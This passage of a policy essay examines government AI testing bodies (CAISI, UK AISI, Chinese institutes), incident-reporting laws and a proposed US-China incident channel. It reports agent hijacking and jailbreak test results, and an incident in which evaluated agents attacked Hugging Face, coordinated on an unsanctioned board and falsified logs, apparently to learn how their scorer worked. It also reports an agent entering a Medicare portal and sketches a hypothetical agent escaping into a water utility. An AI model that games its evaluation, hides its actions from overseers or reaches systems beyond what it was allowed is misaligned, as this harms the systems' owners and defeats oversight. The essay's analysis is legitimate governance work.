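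Like Colville, Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain prominent in China's AI rules, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Later events support Sheehan and Singer on the attention Chinese authorities give to technical safety risks. In September 2026 TC260 published a third version of the framework, and Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI. Colville is still more convincing on the binding rules for chatbots, which put political violations first and don't name weapons.

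Self-interest may motivate the Chinese Communist Party to work on AI safety more than shared values do. The Party wants to stay in control of China, and an AI system that escaped human control would also be outside the Party's control, as Sheehan and Singer note. A novice who used AI to make a pathogen would threaten a one-party state as much as a democracy. The Party therefore has reasons to find out which models are dangerous, even if it doesn't care about foreign opinion.

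Some Chinese experts argue along these lines. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views from May 2026, none of them official policy. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed technical exchanges with the United States on safety evaluation, limited to areas where the two countries clearly share the risks.

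But self-interest leads governments to test only for dangers that officials believe in. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Safety controls can also serve political ends, since the switch that stops a runaway agent could shut down a chatbot that had started to answer candidly about Tiananmen. Most importantly, a government that fears a danger has reason to learn the truth about it, but not necessarily to let the public learn it.

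### Findings that embarrass a government

Chinese institutions publish unflattering results. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The Shanghai laboratory names the well-known Chinese models it tests.

But the companies have some say in what gets tested. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A developer that expects to do badly can choose not to register. Concordia calls itself independent, and its monitoring results have been critical, but it also works with the industry. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026)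 sets out a joint approach to managing the risks of downloadable models. Five of the contributors work for Concordia and three for Z.AI, formerly Zhipu. Such cooperation may well make models safer, but it also means that an evaluator's criticism could offend a partner.

More importantly, these findings embarrass companies or the industry. They contain no accusations against officials and no evidence that the government knew of a danger and kept quiet. A government can tolerate a good deal of criticism of chatbots before its own reputation is at risk.

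The premise that a government will let an embarrassing finding stand is therefore untested in China. It is also unproven for the secret cyber tests that President Trump ordered in June 2026, whose results nobody has to publish. CAISI's reports on Chinese models can't settle the question either, because a foreign rival's failure doesn't embarrass the US government. The premise would be tested in China if a state institute found that a chatbot the CAC had already approved gives working instructions for a nerve agent. It would be tested in the United States if government testers found a serious flaw in a model the armed forces depend on.

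## Who controls government evaluations and their publication

CAISI is the American civilian office most likely to find a serious flaw in a model that the armed forces use, but it might not be free to report one. Between June 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration gave CAISI a new mission, removed its newly appointed head, told it to stop publishing model assessments and brought its senior staff closer to the White House. Press accounts of these steps don't describe any official dictating a test method or altering a finding.

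CAISI has very little legal protection. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in favour of strengthening CAISI, says that no statute sets out its duties and that neither federal agencies nor AI companies have to act on its results. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* nevertheless calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department".

### A new mission

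Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. A press release listed on the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The next month, the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the task of studying how closely advanced Chinese models follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censorship, and of publishing the evaluations "as appropriate". Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted the instruction in a letter to Lutnick.

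The government announced both changes itself, so the evidence for them is solid. The changes reflect the incumbent's agenda and a wish to help American industry. Anyone could read the decisions and object to them.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, to resign after four days in the job. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, which the government had declared a supply chain risk the month before. Some officials felt that the feud with Anthropic was behind his removal, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Several outlets reported the removal, but the explanation comes from unnamed officials.

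Burns's removal looks more like part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic than an attempt to avoid a conflict of interest, which would make it a matter of incumbent priorities. A government could have a good reason for not wanting a former Anthropic employee to supervise tests of Anthropic's models, but Burns's old job was known when he was chosen, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI.

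Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. In his letter, Khanna writes both that Fall resigned and that the White House reportedly ousted him. AP says he resigned. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI, which still had no permanent head in early November.

White House officials had become involved in running CAISI by then. Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage it. The news site The Information reported this in October, citing a senior Commerce official, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It also reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said they were moving because coordination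 problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

On 8 November AP reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP cited two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. They may have been describing the arrangement The Information had reported or a looser one.

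Some people think CAISI could benefit from working closely with the White House, which might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. OpenAI has called for the office to have more resources, as has *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine. Close ties could also help CAISI's test results reach people with authority, and the results do little good otherwise.

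Critics told AP that the findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. The European Court of Justice's idea of prior compliance also applies. If CAISI's staff owe their influence and budget to two White House officials, they have a reason to avoid results those officials would dislike. Coordination, the stated reason for the change, is plausible and would fit ordinary incumbent priorities, but the change makes several kinds of interference easier.

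### The publication halt

In May 2026 an announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI disappeared from the government's website. Transformer noted that the Commerce Department gave no explanation. The *Journal*'s sources said White House officials had ordered the removal while the administration was completing the June executive order. If so, the motive may simply have been an incumbent's wish to keep an agency from acting before the president did.

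A week after Trump signed the order, the *Journal* reported that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models internally. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. When asked, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the administration was "working closely together", but she did not confirm or explain the instruction.

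Defence secrecy is a plausible motive, since powerful hacking models had alarmed the administration. But the assessment CAISI published a month earlier, on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, consisted mostly of scores and prices and would not have helped a hacker. Officials worried about dangerous details could have checked each report before publication.

The *Journal* also reported that some officials thought the order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing, and that they resented Cairncross's growing influence. A rivalry between offices can stop a testing body from publishing its results even if nobody involved cares what those results are.

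Trump's position gives his officials another possible reason not to publish. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An official report that an American model had broken out of its test environment would contradict him. But no source gives this as the reason officials stopped the reports.

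Congress began asking questions on 26 June, when Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's public reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the leadership changes, the removal of the announcement and the halt. Republicans, Democrats and OpenAI all wanted a stronger CAISI.

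The halt had at least one exception. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The administration may have been more willing to publish results about a foreign rival, which would favour domestic industry. Or it may have found it awkward to withhold a report written jointly with UK AISI.

The halt lasted a long time if it was meant to end once the government had implemented the order. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November AP still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national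 security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

### The decisions on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, days after the *Journal*'s report, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two American models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

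According to a U.S. Senate letter (2026) sent by five Democrats on 3 August, the department had cited an unspecified national security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak finding. The letter adds that a defined group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos on 26 June, after private negotiations. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

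CAISI's tests seem to have played a small part in this. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and that Fall was reportedly briefed on its technical capabilities. The following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to reopen access.

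Transformer's account relies partly on other outlets' reporting and on unnamed sources, and its author wanted CAISI to have more power, but it is still more detailed than the government's. CAISI did not publish its results, so outsiders can't tell whether they were evidence for the restriction, evidence against it or inconclusive.

The results would have been useful, because a jailbreak alone does not justify withdrawing a model. In 2025 CAISI found that American models answered 8% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. The decision to withdraw a model should depend on how much harm the answers could do and whether the developer can fix the weakness. The senators asked how the administration would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and repairable flaws from capabilities that create unacceptable risk, a question CAISI's engineers are qualified to help answer.

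Several motives could explain the episode. Officials may have been worried about national security, because Mythos can carry out cyberattacks. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which developed Mythos. But OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration, which suggests that the worry about powerful models went beyond Anthropic.

None of this shows a government acting to protect its hold on power. Stronger evidence would be an order, given shortly before an election, to stop testing whether chatbots give false voting instructions. No source reports anything like that, but a government that controls publication and supervises the staff could give such an order without the public finding out.

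### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's published work on Chinese models includes both security tests and a measure of agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. The first report, from 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results.

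Two of the security findings come from tests of attacks on the models, and neither test requires the tester to hold a view about China. In a hijacking test, an AI agent working for a user encounters malicious instructions meant to divert it. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

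DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test used a dataset of politically sensitive questions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The underlying rates are less dramatic than the ratio. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

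In November 2025 CAISI used an expanded version of the test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The "CCP alignment score" is the average share of Party talking points that a model agrees with in its answers. For example, if testers look for four talking points in an answer and find one, the answer scores 25%. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and even lower in Spanish and Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. CAISI warned against comparing these scores with September's because it had added questions and talking points.

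CAISI also calls the score a measure of censorship, but a model can be censored without agreeing with a talking point, for example if it refuses to discuss Tiananmen. A model could also agree with a talking point because it was trained on Chinese-language news articles, as Ko suspected of the Western models that did worse in Chinese.

An American company choosing a chatbot has good reason to check whether it repeats a foreign government's false claims. The test protects readers from foreign influence, and a model that fails it can stay on the market, unlike a chatbot that fails China's political tests. But a US agency still has to decide which claims are misleading, which is easy for the claim that the Chinese army killed nobody in 1989 but much harder for a claim about Taiwan's legal status.

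The test is also one-sided, because the published findings include no measure of how often American models repeat false claims by American officials. If a Chinese state institute tested foreign models for agreement with the US government but never tested Chinese models for agreement with their own, most American readers would see the test as political. CAISI could answer this objection by asking every model about false official claims from several countries, including the United States.

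CAISI reported the political score separately, so a foreign regulator can use the security results without it. Lutnick's comments made that harder. In the September announcement, he called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A reader who saw the hijacking result alongside that quotation could easily dismiss it as advertising.

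CAISI's later reports contain results that don't suit such a campaign. CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as relatively uncensored in English, and its table shows the model beating GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark. In September 2025 CAISI had emphasised that an American model was 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best, but its May 2026 report found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. This reversal is modest evidence that, at least until May 2026, CAISI could publish results unfavourable to American companies.

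The V4 Pro report also shows how much results depend on method. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matches American models about two months old, whereas CAISI put it about eight months behind the best American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises with ability. CAISI estimates the values that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task.

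OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

The size of the gap depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and gave each field equal weight. Hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so those two benchmarks carried two-fifths of the weight. V4 Pro also had some of its worst results on them, scoring 32% against GPT-5.5's 71% in hacking and 46% against 79% in abstract reasoning. In science and mathematics it was never more than six points behind. If CAISI had weighted all nine benchmarks equally, those two would have carried two-ninths of the weight and the gap would probably have been smaller.

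CAISI's choice is defensible, since mathematics tests on which both models score above 95% do little to show which is better. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. But it doesn't mention publishing that commitment in advance, and some of the benchmarks are not public, so outsiders have to trust CAISI about both the commitment and those benchmarks.

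The V4 Pro report does not include a measure of Party narratives. Khanna complained in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such results, and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda. The report came out a month before the June halt, so the halt can't explain the omission. CAISI may have dropped the test, or run it and withheld the results. The unexplained removal is a warning sign about the scope of its evaluations, although a foreign reader who wants politics kept out of safety testing might welcome the change.

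### Britain's AI Security Institute

The July assessment of Kimi K3 is easier for outsiders to trust because the British and American governments both put their names to it. A British tester had less reason than an American one to favor OpenAI or Anthropic, though Britain is a close American ally and depends on the same companies for access. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Given access to a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network, the model completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In another test of 41 tasks, leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

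UK AISI is much larger than CAISI. Transformer reports that it has more than three times as many staff and almost six times the funding, while AP says CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts $15 million for CAISI in 2026, adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to the regular $10 million. AP's figure is the better guide to what CAISI can count on each year.

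In July 2026 UK AISI published cyber results for two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and announced it would test Kimi K3 the same way. Its findings also reach the public through developers. According to Transformer, OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The difference could mean that UK AISI found more or that CAISI's findings stayed private. A minister would have trouble suppressing a flaw that a developer has already described, but developers can leave out flaws they find embarrassing.

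UK AISI has close ties to the intelligence services and the prime minister. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. The institute also works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The concern about CAISI officials reporting to the White House applies here too. However, Leung's two jobs are public knowledge, and the institute has continued to publish.

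The table below gives the two bodies the same record scores as the invented institute. A score of 1 means there is no sign of interference, and 0 means there is an unexplained event that looks like interference.

| Control point | CAISI's record | Score | UK AISI's record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The government announced a new mission in 2025 and gave reasons | 0.5 | Ministers announced in 2025 that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech | 0.5 |
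| Method | No sign of interference | 1 | No sign of interference | 1 |
| Findings | No sign of alteration | 1 | No sign of alteration | 1 |
| Publication | Officials reportedly stopped most assessments, and the White House didn't explain why | 0 | Results continued to appear in 2026 | 1 |
| Staff and money | The White House removed a new head after four days and gave no public reason | 0 | No sign of interference | 1 |

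CAISI's score for scope would fall to 0 if officials had ordered it to drop the test of Party narratives. The British scores of 1 are provisional because reporters have examined CAISI's troubles much more closely. A score of 1 does not rule out hidden interference in any case.

The law doesn't explain the large difference between the two bodies' records. Neither body has its own statute or any power to regulate developers, and either government can withhold a report without announcing it. A British minister could stop UK AISI's model reports without asking Parliament.

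## Incident reporting and the state's reasons to withhold

When CAISI stopped publishing its assessments, outsiders noticed because they had seen earlier ones and expected more. Incidents follow no schedule, so outsiders don't know when to expect a report. If a tax office's chatbot leaks a thousand people's records and the office doesn't disclose it, outsiders won't know to ask for a report.

Incidents are also harder to check than test results, because an incident happens once, on a live system, and another laboratory can't repeat it. The logs usually belong to the company or agency with the most to lose from releasing them. A government may want to withhold a report because it was the victim and the report would expose its poor defences, or because it caused the harm or approved the model that did. It can also have a good reason to delay publication, since announcing a flaw before anyone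 has fixed it invites others to exploit it.

*中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, relays a CNN report of an incident that a government would have strong reason to hide. In spring 2026 an analyst at the US special operations command reportedly used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If the story is true, the public learned of the error only because people talked to reporters months later.

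### What reporting laws require

A reporting system has to specify what counts as an incident, who reports it, to whom and how quickly, who else is told, and what may be withheld. The rules below differ on nearly all of these points.

| Rule | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's cybersecurity incident measures, in force since November 2025 | Harm to networks, systems or data, graded by severity | Operators of critical infrastructure, to their sector's regulator and the police; most others, to the provincial CAC office | One hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most others, if the incident is serious enough | Higher authorities, for the gravest incidents |
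| China's 2021 rule on software vulnerabilities | Security flaws in network products | Makers of the product, to the industry ministry | Two days | Other security agencies; the public, normally after a fix exists |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national market authority, once the high-risk rules apply | 15 days, or 10 for a death and two for infrastructure | The European Commission |
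| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same serious incidents | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | National authorities, where appropriate |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The governor and legislature, through an anonymised annual summary |
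| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A list close to California's | Large developers, to an office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | The public, through an annual report |

The Chinese measures let political content raise an incident's grade. If intruders tamper with a government website, a major news site or a platform and "illegal and harmful information" spreads widely as a result, that alone can put the incident in the most serious class, alongside long failures of critical infrastructure. The category covers banned political slogans, which endanger nobody's life, as well as content that would worry officials anywhere, such as a false evacuation order posted by hackers on a government site.

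This criterion applies only after tampering. If a chatbot gives a candid answer about Tiananmen without having been hacked, Article 14 of the 2023 interim rules on generative AI applies instead. The provider must stop the output, correct the model, for example by retraining it, and report the answer to the authorities as illegal content.

California's definition also leaves out many incidents, but its high threshold spares companies paperwork and has no obvious connection with protecting officials. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that escapes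 and is caught before it hurts anyone may therefore go unreported, leaving the state's engineers unaware of the near miss.

Short reporting deadlines help responders, but they also give officials time to decide what to tell everyone else. A Chinese power company that reports a failure within an hour gets help quickly, and the authorities learn of the failure before most customers do. China's reporting measures don't require the authorities to tell the public. The measures do encourage operators to report honestly, by allowing lighter treatment for those that took reasonable precautions and reported properly.

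The vulnerability rule raises a sharper conflict, because a government that learns of an unrepaired flaw can have it fixed or use it for spying. The rule also forbids people to give unpublished details of a flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021, China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported to the ministry a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. An Alibaba engineer had told the software's maintainers, who could repair it.

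The US government also keeps some flaws secret. Its agencies use a formal, largely secret process to weigh disclosing a flaw against its intelligence value. The process covers flaws the government has found or acquired, and doesn't oblige companies to report the ones they discover. If an AI company had to report every jailbreak to a government, that government would have a similar choice between using the reports for defence and using them for attack.

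Confidentiality also has benefits. California exempts companies' incident reports from its public records law, so a developer can describe a failure without giving instructions to criminals or evidence to a competitor. The annual summary, which begins in 2027, will combine incidents and remove names. This protects companies that report frankly, but it would also let an official hide an embarrassing incident in the combined figures.

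The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. According to the Hindustan Times, the charter of the task force led by Jay Clayton proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force has 120 days to report. Whether incident notices go to a political or a technical office matters at least as much as whether they become compulsory.

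### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

The public learned of the most serious known break-in by AI agents from its victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a cyber evaluation.

OpenAI published a technical report in August, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reviews. According to METR, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

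No government had to approve these disclosures. Hugging Face had users to warn and no reason to protect OpenAI, and its early announcement made it hard for OpenAI to stay quiet. The reviewers depended on OpenAI for the agents' messages and reasoning, which no outsider could have recorded. Still, the account had several authors with different interests, unlike most official incident reports.

In the other case, the victim was a government. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, but the Australian government received a report only in September. Until then, Australian officials had either not noticed the access or had noticed it and kept quiet, and an outsider could not have told which. OpenAI may also have had an ordinary reason for the delay, such as a slow review of old logs. A government that relies on the developer to learn that its own systems were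 breached is also poorly placed to tell its citizens promptly.

A good engineer would want to study both incidents, but California's law would not clearly have required a report of either. Nobody is known to have died or been injured. The falsified logs might bring the Hugging Face attack under the law's category on deception, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived their developer and how much catastrophic risk they showed. The Medicare access probably falls outside the law altogether.

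### What aviation rules can and can't force

Aviation has the best-developed rules for reporting accidents that embarrass a state. They are in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, maintains. The country where a plane crashes investigates to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Its investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. Countries with a stake in the aircraft, such as the one that designed it, may send representatives.

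Annex 13 also requires the investigating country to publish its final report as soon as possible, and within 12 months if it can. If it misses that date, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing the investigation's progress and any safety issues.

China Eastern flight MU5735 crashed in southern China on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) led the investigation although it also regulates the airlines, which seems to conflict with the rule on independence. CAAC issued statements on the first two anniversaries but none on the third, and more than three years after the crash it had published no final report. In a reply to an information request that circulated online in 2025, CAAC reportedly refused to release the findings, saying that publication could endanger national security and social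 stability.

The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported in May 2022 that American officials' preliminary assessment was that someone in the cockpit had put the plane into its dive. If that is right, the final report would distress families and damage a state-owned airline, but it is hard to see how it would threaten Communist Party rule. "Social stability" is so broad a ground that an official can invoke it without showing any such threat. CAAC might also fear copycats, though it could address that risk by leaving out details.

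ICAO's rules did not force China to publish, but because they call for a statement on each anniversary, outsiders could see that the third had passed without one. The United States, where Boeing designed the aircraft, also had a right to take part in the investigation, so China was not the only government with evidence.

An AI rule could copy aviation's timetable by requiring a government that has acknowledged an incident to give the public a report or an explanation each year. The rule would not help with incidents nobody knows about. A crashed airliner can't be hidden for long, but an AI agent can enter a health portal in June without the public learning of it until September.

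### The US-China incident channel

An AI incident can also cross a border before either government understands it. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. An American AI agent that accidentally entered a Chinese power grid would look much like an American cyberattack.

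In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House text uses "SI" where the Chinese text uses "AI", and it gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026".

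Neither text defines an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement also didn't say when the channel would start or what information the two sides would share. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described an emergency hotline and named runaway agents as a main risk, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by mid-November public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

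Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when reporters asked which ones, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). Bessent later announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

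The formal exchange was apparently a separate meeting. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen might satisfy a loose reading of "by November", but it did not settle how the channel would work.

The dialogue's first session took place in September within the two countries' trade talks, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to China's Commerce Ministry in 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Senior negotiators can get decisions made quickly, but they also have tariffs and chips to bargain over, and a government that hopes for an imminent trade deal has a reason to delay an embarrassing incident notice until afterwards. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that at the first government talks on AI, in Geneva in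 2024, the Chinese delegation wanted export controls lifted, while the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue kept separate from export controls, with no concessions on either side.

Older hotlines have failed for political reasons. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh note that calls on the Beijing-Washington line went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and an air collision near Hainan in 2001. The two militaries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, which is too slow for responding to an AI agent that can cross a network in minutes.

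Karson and Koh therefore propose a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, limited to technical facts and excluding questions of blame. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property so badly that it requires an urgent, large-scale response. A chatbot's remarks about Tiananmen would not qualify, and the Medicare access probably would not either. In comments to VOA, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a lower threshold, under which an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would trigger a notice. This would catch more early warnings but also produce many more notices for the two sides to argue about.

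The choice of staff is harder to keep free of politics. Karson and Koh suggest staff from the State Department and CAISI on the American side, and from the foreign ministry and the CAC on the Chinese side. The CAC has the technical knowledge, but it also enforces censorship and is both a Party organ and a state agency. Karson and Koh want it to take part as a state agency. That would improve appearances, but its officials would still answer to the same leaders. On the American side, CAISI's staff have been drawn closer to the White House.

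Triolo thinks both governments first need domestic rules that require major companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped but argue that waiting for it could take too long. They are right that the two sides can agree on a form and a telephone number now. But a government can't warn its counterpart about something its own companies haven't disclosed, and even the fastest hotline can't give timely warning after a three-month delay like the one over the Medicare portal.

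### A notice with little political content

Suppose an American developer's agent leaves a test environment and enters the control systems of a Chinese city's water utility. The developer stops the agents it knows about after 50 minutes, but can't rule out others. An American official could send this notice:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 2027-004, sent 14 March 2027, 09:40 UTC |
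| Event | An AI agent left a test environment and logged in to industrial control systems without permission |
| First known activity | 08:05 UTC |
| Current state | Known agents stopped at 08:55; others may still be running |
| Where to look | Attached list of network addresses the agent used and systems it reached |
| How to recognise it | A string of text that appears in each of its requests |
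| How to stop it | Block the listed addresses and reset passwords on the listed systems |
| Known harm | None confirmed; pump settings may have changed |
| Request | Confirm receipt by 10:40 and report any activity after 08:55 |
| Next update | 12:00 UTC |

The notice leaves out which company built the agent, who approved the test and how the agent escaped, none of which an engineer at the water utility needs to know to act on it. It also omits the agent's instructions, in keeping with Singer's advice that neither side should reveal how it gets models to disclose sensitive data. The notice has no field for offensive opinions, so a Chinese official could not use it to complain about an American chatbot that wrote leaflets calling for elections in China.

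The notice can't prove that the intrusion was an accident, since a government could send the same one to cover an attack. But it gives the recipient facts to check against the utility's own logs and a way to shut the agent out. A government that wanted its attack to succeed would be reluctant to provide either. It could still give up one group of agents to distract from another, so the recipient should keep searching even after blocking the listed addresses.

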